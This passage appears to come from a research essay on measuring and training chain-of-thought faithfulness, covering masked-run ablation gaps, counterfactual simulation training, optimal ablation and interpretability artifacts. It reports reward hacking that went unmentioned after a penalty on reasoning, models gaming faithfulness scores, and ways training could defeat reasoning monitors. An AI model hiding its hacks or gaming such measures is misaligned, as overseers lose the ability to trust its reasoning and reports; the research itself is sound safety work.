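None of this requires the model to represent the reward or plan to exploit it, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. We can calculate where the gap between the full and masked runs is steepest. Let $p$ be the full run's output probabilities and $q$ the masked run's. The slope of $D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q)$ is $q_i - p_i$ with respect to the masked run's logit for option $i$, and $p_i(\ln(p_i/q_i) - D_{\text{KL}})$ with respect to the full run's.

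At the toy model's numbers, the vector of slopes has length 0.83 for the masked run and 0.15 for the full run. Moving the masked scores therefore widens the gap more than five times as fast as moving the full scores by the same amount. The masked-run length grows as that run gets worse, reaching about 1.39 if the run becomes certain of B. The full run is already confident, so improving it further can widen the gap only slightly.

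Two identical runs have no slope, so training needs a small difference to start from. Suppose the masked run gives A a probability of 0.90 and the full run gives it 0.97. The masked slope for A is then −0.07, and an update that widens the gap lowers the masked score for A, which makes the next slope steeper. Real reliance requires a larger change, because the model has to use the content of its reasoning in the answer and also weaken a direct route from the prompt that already gives right answers. The task loss does not reward replacing one route with the other.

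The factor of five is only a rough guide, because these slopes are for the output scores and an update to the weights moves both runs at once. Similar evidence comes from a different kind of training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of models to have different input gradients, to encourage them to use different features. Many solutions meet this constraint with gradients that differ only in directions in which natural inputs never vary, so the models' predictions on natural data don't change. The paper adds a penalty to keep the gradients within the directions of natural variation. Wang and colleagues, who trained on masked pictures, also reported loss hacking.

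The slope argument assumes that gradients pass through the masked run, as they do when the gap is a term in the loss. Many methods for written reasoning instead add the gap to the reward only as a number, and GRPO compares only attempts at the same question. If the mask hides all the reasoning, the masked run is identical for each attempt. If the attempts also reach the same answer, and the reward is the rise in that answer's log-probability over the masked run, then damage to the masked run adds the same amount to every attempt's reward. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average, so training doesn't reward breaking the masked run in this case.

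That closes this version of the loophole, but the reward is still uninformative because it only ranks attempts by how confident the model is after each one. In *CRoS*, Yu and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving out a reward computed by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens. The comparison run doesn't depend on what the reasoning said, so differences in reward may mostly reflect differences in the final answers.

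### How far the task reward and shared weights constrain the masked run

Defenders of the practice can reply that $f'$ would not arise in practice. The same matrices compute the masked and unmasked runs, so a circuit that gets the answer from the prompt will normally operate in both. To break only the masked run, training has to build something like the toy model's gate, and the weights that implement it will also affect ordinary inputs that resemble masked ones. A picture with 60% of its patches blanked somewhat resembles a photograph of a partly hidden object. A question with no reasoning after it resembles the many questions in pretraining text that are followed directly by an answer. If the damage spreads to such cases and they occur in the task data, both accuracy and the task reward fall.

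This is a good reply where masked and ordinary inputs overlap. Where they don't, it depends on the network being unable to tell them apart, and Slack and colleagues found them easy to distinguish. When the data was reduced to two dimensions, real records and LIME's altered copies had visibly different distributions, and an off-the-shelf classifier was enough to run the switch. A block of identical blank patches should be even easier to detect. Pretraining also gives the masked run a sensible starting point, but later training can move it away. If that training includes no questions answered directly, the task loss does nothing to preserve the ability to answer that way.

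The defenders have some experimental support. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) rewarded reasoning that carried more information about the model's output, and checked whether models would game this by copying the output into the reasoning. In one condition, the prompt explained how the reward worked and how to exploit it. The models sometimes tried, but mostly did not game the reward. The paper suggests that models without such an explanation may not have been aware enough of their situation to explore the strategy. That would be reassuring about strategies that a model has to find by chance while writing. It is less relevant to a loss with gradients through the masked run, because gradient descent can damage that run even if the model never tries to game the reward.

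Masked training on right answers can also make the toy solution lose more than it gains if, as before, the training's weight $\alpha$ exceeds the weight $\lambda$ on the gap. If the toy model's 97% confidence is well calibrated, guessing evenly under the mask instead of giving the answer it has already worked out gains it 1.22λ from the gap term but loses it 1.22α from masked training. The model therefore does better to answer, and its gap vanishes. A model that can't find the answer without its reasoning keeps its gap.

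This works better for pictures than for reasoning. A question about a photograph usually doesn't contain the answer, so training with the photograph masked can't teach the model to recover it. But a mathematics problem determines its answer, and the reasoning adds computation rather than new facts. Training the masked run on right answers therefore encourages the model to answer without its reasoning, and *Masked Self-Distillation* assumes that a model can learn to do this.

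A frozen scorer like the one in *CRoS* avoids the toy solution in a different way, but it measures how much the starting model depends on the text. If the trained model learned to ignore its own reasoning, the scores would not reflect this.

### An accident at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which training changed a measured indicator without removing what it indicated. A penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.

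The figures come from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

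If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were about 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The large drop in telltale vocabulary would overstate even the change in how often the model admitted to hacking.

The accident supports the underdetermination argument. A reward for results leaves the wording of the reasoning largely unconstrained, much as it leaves the masked run unconstrained in ablation-based training. Penalizing the wording changed it, but the hacking continued. However, there was no ablation and the model worked from ordinary inputs throughout, so the accident is not evidence about artifacts from unfamiliar states. It also happened in a small run that was not part of any production model, and the penalty acted on the model's written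 text, so we can't infer from the figures how readily training would exploit a masked run.

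## The case for scoring reliance on natural inputs instead

Under the third view, a researcher skips the masked run and compares the model's answers to two ordinary prompts that differ in some respect. To test whether the written reasoning fairly describes what the model relies on, the researcher checks whether someone reading it could have predicted the second answer.

Such a score uses only ordinary runs on readable text, so blank patches and blocked attention can't introduce artifacts. It also narrows the loophole from underdetermination, because a user might well ask the reworded question. If training makes the model's answer to that question worse, the task loss rises wherever the task data contain similar questions.

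*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines a test of this kind for language models, counterfactual simulatability. A good explanation lets a reader correctly infer how the model would answer new inputs.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turned the test into a training method. One example asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment planted in the prompt wrongly marks the option "four times as much" as correct. Each round of training has five steps.

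1. The researchers pair the prompt with a counterfactual version, which here is the same question without the comment.
2. The model reasons and answers on both. It chooses "four times" with the comment and "twice" without it.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the counterfactual. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. In this case the model had merely written that the marked option was correct, which misled the simulator. The simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone, as a baseline.
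4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites unfaithful reasoning, in up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training raises the probability of the faithful texts and lowers that of the unfaithful ones. Examples where the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction get five times the weight.

After training, the model works out that the force would double, says that the marked answer seems physically wrong, and writes that it will follow the note anyway. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model follows the note, so a model that defers to planted comments can score perfectly as long as its reasoning makes the deference predictable.

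Hase and Potts trained separately on two kinds of counterfactual. Cue-based ones add or remove a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key. For generic ones, a language model writes a related question, perhaps swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a different mixture. They kept a generic question only if the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't predict the model just by solving the problem.

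### What improved, and by which route

With cues, the simulator is in effect a monitor that looks for hidden influence, and plain accuracy would flatter it. The training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 35% of MMLU questions. A monitor that always reported "no influence" would therefore be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates instead,

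$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. The lazy monitor scores zero.

Training raised this figure by about 35 points on MMLU, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The baseline given only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text. The gain also carried over to hints that were not used in training. Larger models gained more than small ones, and the largest one trained, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters.

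Generic counterfactuals produced far smaller gains, around 2 points of simulator accuracy. On two of the four main datasets, the advantage of reading the reasoning over reading only the answer grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. On the other two, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, and the reasoning contributed nothing extra. There was no improvement on MMLU.

So a model can also raise a score on natural inputs the easy way, by changing its answers. The extra weight in step 5 causes a similar problem. The answer-only baseline usually fails when a cue has swayed the model, so the heavily weighted examples are mostly ones in which the model gave in to a cue, and training on them also reinforces giving in. Hase and Potts found that a weight above five can make the model more susceptible to cues. They also mix counterfactual questions and the model's own answers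 to them into the training data, to keep those answers from changing. Both side effects are more manageable than a broken masked run because they are changes in ordinary behaviour, which anyone can measure by counting answers.

The rewriting step accounts for much of the method's efficiency. The method reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning on the same reward took more than ten, which is the basis for the claim that it is five times as efficient. It also did better on unfamiliar cues (81% against about 67%) and barely changed the length of the reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning increased it from 137 words to 187. However, a rewritten text is not a record of how the model reached its answer. The rewriter has seen both answers and, when a cue has succeeded, is instructed to argue for the uncued answer first and then announce a change of mind. The low false-alarm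 rate shows that the trained model doesn't claim to have been swayed by every hint, but the score doesn't measure whether the model now decides in the way it describes.

When cues argued against an option, for example by labelling it incorrect, G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, while cues in favour of an option took the same model from 34% to 72%. The small gain is hard to explain, because Hase and Potts had trained the model on these cues and it fitted its training examples perfectly. It didn't generalise to new questions, and they suspect the reason is an old weakness of language models with negation.

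### Which counterfactuals, and who reads the explanation

There was also no transfer between cue-based and generic training, which suggests that the method teaches a model to disclose the kinds of influence it has been tested on. A further experiment supports this reading. Hase and Potts moved the cue into the counterfactual question, so that the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it. The model ended up guessing which cues to discuss, because a short reasoning text cannot cover every possible change to a prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a reader may be able to predict an answer from reasoning that omits a cue, so an omission can mean the reasoning is incomplete rather than false.

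Strong models also increasingly ignore planted hints, and if a hint never changes an answer, there is no influence to disclose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that synthetic edits such as these can also fall outside the natural distribution. When they applied an earlier editing method to breast-cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. Editing the text therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic input, although the model still computes its response in the normal way.

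Their alternative draws both inputs from real data. Given a record such as a patient or an employee, they look for another in the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The test is whether a predictor model forecasts the second answer better after reading the explanation of the first. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

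If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, this normalized simulatability gain is 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Hiding the reasoning might have shown whether the answer depended on it, but could not have exposed the role of sex.

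*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes another way to widen coverage. Its system searches a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then has an agent test possible causes with 5 to 15 edits. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut that to 1 in 30. An investigation costs $1 to $2 with a leading model, and cheaper models can complete successful ones for less than a tenth of that.

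This gives a trainer thousands of counterfactuals that nobody had to think of in advance. Models trained to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour got better at it on new investigations and on planted hints, which they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. On held-out investigations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues trained on written explanations without a simulator's reward, so this is not a failure of Counterfactual Simulation Training. But it shows that the same text can raise one reader's accuracy and lower another's, which is a problem for any method that relies on a single reader.

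The simulator can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on a test set where the classifiers were right half the time. Given only the task and the class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets, and explanations added little. When the class names were hidden behind labels such as "Class_0", the best-scoring "explanation" just named the predicted class, which revealed the hidden label but not how the classifier worked. Counterfactual Simulation Training uses an answer-only baseline and a filter for disagreement, which are sensible precautions against simulators that guess correctly without the explanation. It is harder to rule out explanations that give away the answer, because when the counterfactual removes a cue, the ideal reasoning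 states the answer the model would give without it.

A simulator also adds more computation than one extra masked run. For each cued question, it predicts with and without the reasoning, using a majority vote of three samples, and then checks every attempted rewrite. The cost is still modest at small scale. Hase and Potts trained a 20-billion-parameter model on 800 questions in two and a half hours for about $6.25.

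Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, do not use the simulator. They insert a word or a biasing phrase into a prompt and reward an explanation for mentioning it if and only if it changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. But a model trained on inserted words reached only 0.18 on biasing phrases, and a second model showed no such transfer. The influence labels also came from the model before training, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect the model's decisions drifting towards those labels.

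### Prediction without cause

Even a perfect simulator would measure how well an explanation predicts a model's answers, and an explanation can predict an answer that it played no part in producing. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family), which they take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes kept between 88% and 95% of the original gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the explained model's computation. A well-informed outsider can therefore produce most of what this score rewards. Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access in their training experiments, where a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other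 model did.

The best reply from defenders of ablation is Jia and colleagues' argument that only an intervention on the chain of thought can show that the answer needed it. Of the two arithmetic models described earlier, only one takes its answer from its working. When a number in the question changes, both write correct new working and give the correct new answer. A simulator predicts them equally well, so they earn the same reward, even though hiding the working would tell them apart.

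Mayne and colleagues accept the distinction but don't think it is important. They argue that as models become able to do more reasoning in a single pass, explanations will less often cause the answer, so we should want explanations to be accurate whether or not they are causal. That is persuasive for some purposes, such as auditing loan decisions. An auditor wants to know whether the outcome would have changed if the applicant's sex were different, and it hardly matters whether the written reasons produced the decision or only accompanied it. The argument is less persuasive for someone who monitors reasoning in the hope that a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down. The arithmetic model that ignores its written working could stop writing it accurately tomorrow and still give right answers, and a monitor could not have foreseen this from a record of good predictions.

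Jia and colleagues also object that hints and edits need a new design for every task, and that simulation training needs an auxiliary model. Their own training method changes only the gradient update and needs neither. But they used planted hints to evaluate their masked measure. They consider the approaches compatible because a simulation reward and a restricted update act on different parts of training.

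## Do ablations push a model off-distribution, and when does that matter?

An intervention of the kind that Jia and colleagues defend is informative only if the rest of the network keeps working as usual, but an ablation usually leaves it with a combination of internal values that no input would have produced. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any change to it creates a combination with almost no chance of occurring naturally. By that strict standard, almost every ablation pushes the model off-distribution. Many of these combinations do no harm. The harm depends on whether later layers respond to the unnatural part and on what someone wants to conclude from the result.

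### What each ablation removes and adds

Suppose a model reads a description of a square tile and outputs its area. One component holds the side length, which is 1 or 3 equally often, and a later layer squares it, so the full model outputs 1 or 9. We measure the gap as the average squared difference between the full and ablated outputs because it is simpler to calculate than a KL divergence.

A model that has lost only the side length should answer 5, the average area. It is then off by 4 every time, for an average squared gap of 16, which is the lowest possible without knowing the tile. The lost information therefore accounts for 16, and anything above that is an artifact of the ablation.

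| Ablation | Side length put in | Area given | Average gap | Lost information | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 | 16 | 25 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Resample | 1 or 3, at random | 1 or 9 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Noise | true side plus or minus 1 | 0, 4 or 16 | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| Optimal | 2.24 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Zero ablation sets the side length to zero, which gives a tile with no area. Mean ablation sets it to the average and does much better here, but the resulting area is 4 rather than the average area of 5, because squaring isn't linear.

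Resample ablation inserts only side lengths that occur in the data, but half the time it inserts the wrong one, and the output is then off by 8. An artifact of 16 can therefore arise even though every value is natural, which is why Li and Janson's notion of spoofing includes making the model treat one input as another. Keeping the network on-distribution does not ensure that the gap measures only lost information.

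Adding noise removes less information than the other methods. A noisy value of 0 can only have come from a side of 1, and a value of 4 only from a side of 3, so anyone who knew how the noise worked could recover the true side half the time. The later layer just squares the noisy value, so a 4 becomes an area of 16, which no tile has. The gap of 21 therefore combines a smaller loss of information with a sizeable artifact.

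### Optimal ablation

The last row of the table is the method that Li and Janson propose. Write $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ for the model's output on input $x$ when component $A$ is forced to take the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the chosen measure of difference. Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(x, a),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big).$$

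There is usually no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed.

No other total ablation gives a smaller gap. To prove this, let $g(a)$ be the average gap for a fixed constant $a$. A total ablation draws its replacement independently of the input, so every value of $a$ is paired with the same mix of inputs, and the gap is the average of $g(a)$ over the draws. That average can't be lower than the lowest value of $g$, which is $g(a^*)$. The proof doesn't hold if the replacement depends on the input. In the tile example, adding noise of plus or minus 0.1 gives a gap of only about 0.2, far below 16, because the noisy value still reveals the side.

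We can then split the gap from any total ablation into $g(a^*)$ and the rest. Li and Janson attribute all of the rest to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input but does less damage. However, $g(a^*)$ can include spoofing as well as lost information, because if a component always carries strong and exact information, every constant may cause some spoofing in the later layers.

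They measured the split on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification and use it as a standard test case. For the median component, the optimal gap was 33% of the gap from mean ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation. By this measure, about two-thirds of a typical mean-ablation gap and nearly nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation gap were artifacts.

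The artifacts also affect how components rank. For a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with this ranking, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Zero ablation's weak agreement suggests that its artifacts vary widely across components, though the reference is not ground truth.

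The choice of constant matters even more when a researcher ablates most of the network to test a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out the task alone. With 1,000 connections left intact, the best circuits had a gap 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. The circuit that researchers had worked out by hand also compared better with the alternatives under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. Under the other methods, automatic search found smaller circuits with gaps about 85% lower.

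Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods had penalised a good circuit for artifacts. That seems likely, but constants chosen to make a circuit succeed could also switch on mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. They acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

### Noise against replacement tokens

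Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the key words in a prompt, either adding noise to their embeddings or substituting similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Their experiments restore information instead of removing it. They ran a model on the intact prompt and on the corrupted one, then reran the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the intact run. The more the right answer recovers, the more important the component appears.

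On 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, matching an influential earlier account of where such models retrieve facts, but the peak was barely visible with replacement words. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The two methods also picked out different attention heads on the task with names, whichever metric they used. On some arithmetic tasks, though, replacement produced the more concentrated pattern.

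The disagreement alone doesn't show which method is at fault, so Zhang and Nanda looked inside the network. GPT-2 small has a few "name mover" heads that copy a name into the answer. On intact prompts, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name with the other one, the heads attended to the other name instead and otherwise behaved as before. When they added noise to the repeated name, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other.

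They read the split as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism. But lost information alone could produce it, because a model without information about which name was repeated should give the two names similar probabilities. In a further experiment, they restored the values of the heads that largely determine what the name movers copy. With replacement words, this brought back the model's full preference for the correct name (1.04 on a scale where the intact run scores 1), but with noise it brought back only 0.49. Lost information doesn't explain the noise result as easily, because the relevant information was available again and the name movers still didn't work properly. Another head, which earlier research had found to help with the task, appeared to be harmful under noise.

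Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model. They recommend using replacement words wherever suitable ones exist, but they do not claim that the results obtained with noise are illusory.

### One circuit, many scores

When the discoverers of the human-made circuit for the names task replaced every component outside it with a mean value, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name over the wrong one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated this test with small changes in method. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%. Resampling instead of using means lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means the isolated circuit preferred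 the wrong name.

The average also hid wide variation between sentences, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The original method averaged across sentences first and then calculated the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure.

One reply is that these methods measure different things, so their results should differ. The paper largely accepts this, and concludes that "the ablation partly determines the task". Its clearest example is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection inside it carries many values, but the program uses only the token positions, which are the same for every input.

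Resampling that connection leaves the positions unchanged and has no effect, whereas zeroing it destroys them. The connection belongs to the circuit if working out the positions is part of the task, and not otherwise. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with three methods based on resampling, all of which appeared to fail. When the paper defined the correct circuit by resampling too, and ablated individual connections throughout, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

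This reply accounts for disagreements about constants, but it doesn't explain why the score on the names task rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. The question is the same whether the mean comes from a few sentences or a hundred. A mean over a few sentences probably retains traces of particular names, in which case the lower score is an artifact.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

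*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines whether departures from natural states matter. It opens with a proof that some departures are unavoidable. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Such swaps are guaranteed to produce natural states only if any value of one neuron can occur with any values of the others. Where neurons are correlated, enough swaps will eventually produce an unnatural state.

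Grant and colleagues then measured the departure for three methods in use on language models:

- adding the difference between the average hidden states of two classes;
- replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction from a small number of learned features;
- finding the directions that encode a variable, and swapping only the values along them.

They compared the altered states with natural ones using earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. They didn't measure zero or mean ablation, but the finding probably extends to both, because these methods do less to preserve the rest of the hidden state.

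Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer only adds two numbers, the natural state (2, 2) and the unnatural state (5, −1) both give 4. The difference between them, (3, −3), lies in the layer's null space, which means that adding it to a state doesn't change the layer's output. A departure can also be harmless when the layer's output depends only on the sign of one value. An intervention can then combine a positive value with another value that never accompanies it in natural states, and the output stays on the same side of the decision boundary as long as the first value stays positive.

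Other departures activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns a state to class A when its score is above zero. One of its units computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs the result only if it is positive, which it never is for the four natural states, two from each class. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which alone moves the state into class A. A researcher who expected the added vector to turn B into A would count this as a success, although no natural A state activates that unit.

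When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states, the effect disappeared, which they take as confirmation that leaving the natural states had caused it. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two A states, and the network gives it a score of 0, so it doesn't count as A even though both A states do. The network can therefore treat an average of natural states differently from the states themselves, which is a problem for mean ablation.

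A hidden pathway can also produce what Grant and colleagues call dormant changes, which affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered state still gives A in most contexts, but a context signal between 0.75 and 1 switches the output to a third class, C. A signal that weak never does this to a natural state. Someone who tested the intervention only with weaker signals would have judged it safe. Finding every dormant change would require testing every context, which isn't feasible. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting the size of the departure and testing in varied contexts. They also offer an auxiliary loss that keeps altered states closer to natural ones.

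They stress that whether a departure from the distribution is harmful depends on the claim being made. A departure in the null space of a whole block of layers is harmless if the claim is about what the block computes, but may be harmful if the claim is about a step inside it.

### When a part in use looks unused

The errors described so far overstate a part's importance. An ablation can also understate it, because other parts of the network compensate for the part's removal.

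Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two routes each add 4 to the logit of the right one. The full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9997. Ablating one route lowers this to 0.982, a gap of only 0.016 nats. If the model had only that route, ablating it would make the two answers equally likely, a gap of 0.60 nats. The ablated route adds 4 to the logit in both models, but the gap is nearly 40 times smaller when the other route is present.

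This is overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. In self-repair, the remaining parts also change what they do after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* is the best-known description of self-repair in language models, where damaging one pathway causes others to compensate and preserve the output. Repair can happen without a dedicated backup, because many transformers rescale the final hidden state to a standard length before computing the output. Suppose that two heads each write (3, 4) and nothing else contributes. Their total, (6, 8), is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8). If one head is zeroed, the total is (3, 4), which is also rescaled to (0.6, 0.8), so the ablation has no effect on the output.

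Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a similar effect in written reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. They then changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next number changed to match. For the second addition, it did in only 21.1% of 256 problems, which would normally suggest that the model makes little use of the preceding step.

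They suspected instead that the model detected the altered digit and stopped relying on it. To test this, they recorded attention patterns from ordinary runs on other problems and imposed them on the altered runs, so that attention couldn't shift in response to the change. The next number then followed the altered digit 73.3% of the time. To check whether freezing the attention had itself caused the increase, they also imposed patterns recorded from altered runs. The rate was then 14.7%, so the increase came from the ordinary patterns.

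This is good evidence that the edit changed the mechanism it was meant to measure, at least for one step of an easy task. The 73.3% figure may not match how often the model relies on the step in ordinary use, because combining altered text with ordinary attention also puts the model in an unnatural state. Kang and colleagues think reasoning text is especially prone to the problem because it contains many redundant steps, and they cite earlier work by Aaron Mueller that links such side effects to overdetermination.

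The result is a problem for editing text as an alternative to ablation. A wrong digit in an otherwise correct calculation is readable, but it conflicts with the question and the earlier steps. If a model detects the conflict and recovers, it will look as though it never used the reasoning.

### What a gradient would do with these errors

The part of the gap that gradient descent can increase most easily differs between the methods.

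A model can easily raise the zero-ablation gap by adding a constant that a later layer removes. Suppose that the component in the tile model adds 10 to every side length and the later layer subtracts it again, so every area is still correct. Zeroing the component now makes the later layer compute (0 − 10)², or 100, and the average gap rises from 41 to 9,041. A reward for the zero-ablation gap would strongly favour this change, although the model depends on the side length exactly as before. In the terms of the compiled transformer, the reward would encourage the model to send constants through the chosen part. The change doesn't affect the mean-ablation gap, which stays at 17.

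Mean ablation has a different weakness, because it sets the side to 2 and no real tile has a side of 2. Suppose the later layer computes $a^2 + k(a-1)(3-a)$ instead of $a^2$. The added term is zero at 1 and 3, so $k$ can take any value without changing the output for a real tile, but the gap under mean ablation becomes $16 + (k-1)^2$. Starting from $k = 0$, training to widen the gap would push $k$ down without limit. The gap is 17 at $k = 0$ and 137 at $k = -10$.

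Optimal ablation removes this incentive. However training changes the function between 1 and 3, a continuous function that outputs 1 at one end and 9 at the other must output 5 somewhere in between. The optimal constant will be at such a point, so the gap stays at 16. Real outputs have many dimensions and need not pass through their average, but the proof still ensures that the optimal gap never exceeds the resampling gap. In the tile model, that ceiling is 32 and depends only on the outputs for real tiles, which the task loss keeps fixed. In a real network, the resampled value is combined with activations it wouldn't naturally occur with, so the task loss fixes the ceiling less firmly. The trainer also has to keep recomputing the constant as the weights change, because an outdated constant has the same problem as any other fixed value.

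Noise works less well with the reversed objective, which penalises the gap. The later layer can learn to treat a noisy value of 0 as a side of 1 and a noisy value of 4 as a side of 3, and to answer 5 when the value is 2. This cuts the gap from 21 to 8, but the model still gets the side length entirely from the forbidden component.

Training can change the weights in hidden pathways without affecting the task loss. In the network that Grant and colleagues constructed, the silent unit feeds into the score with a weight of 1. Raising this weight to 100 leaves the score of every natural state unchanged, so the task loss has zero gradient with respect to that weight, but the altered state's score rises from 0.5 to 50.

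A departure that is harmless at first may not stay harmless during training, because a layer's null space changes with its weights. The layer that adds two numbers has weights (1, 1), so it outputs 4 for both the natural state (2, 2) and a hypothetical ablated state (5, −1). A gradient step of size 0.01 to raise the ablated output adds 0.01 times the ablated state to the weights, making them (1.05, 0.99). The ablated output rises by 0.26 and the natural output by only 0.08. The task loss will counteract the 0.08, but not the other 0.18, which arises because the layer now responds to a direction it previously ignored. The distinction between harmless and harmful departures is therefore less useful for training than for studying a finished model.

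When training rewards a larger ablation gap, redundancy steers it towards weakening the backup route. In the model with two routes, strengthening the ablated route without limit raises the gap only from 0.016 to 0.018 nats, while removing the backup raises it to 0.60. A designer may welcome this if the ablated route runs through the written reasoning and the backup runs directly from the prompt. But removing the backup also lowers the full run's reliability from 0.9997 to 0.982, and the reasoning contributes no more than before. If training instead penalizes the gap, redundancy hides a violation, because the penalty is almost zero while the forbidden route is still in use.

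Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests a problem with rewarding a model for being sensitive to edits in its reasoning. A model that notices a wrong digit and recovers the right sum would get less reward than one that copies the error forward. Rewarding sensitivity would therefore train the model to stop checking its work. The task reward might not prevent this, because ordinary runs on easy sums contain few errors to catch.

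## Is attention an explanation, and what does blocking it remove?

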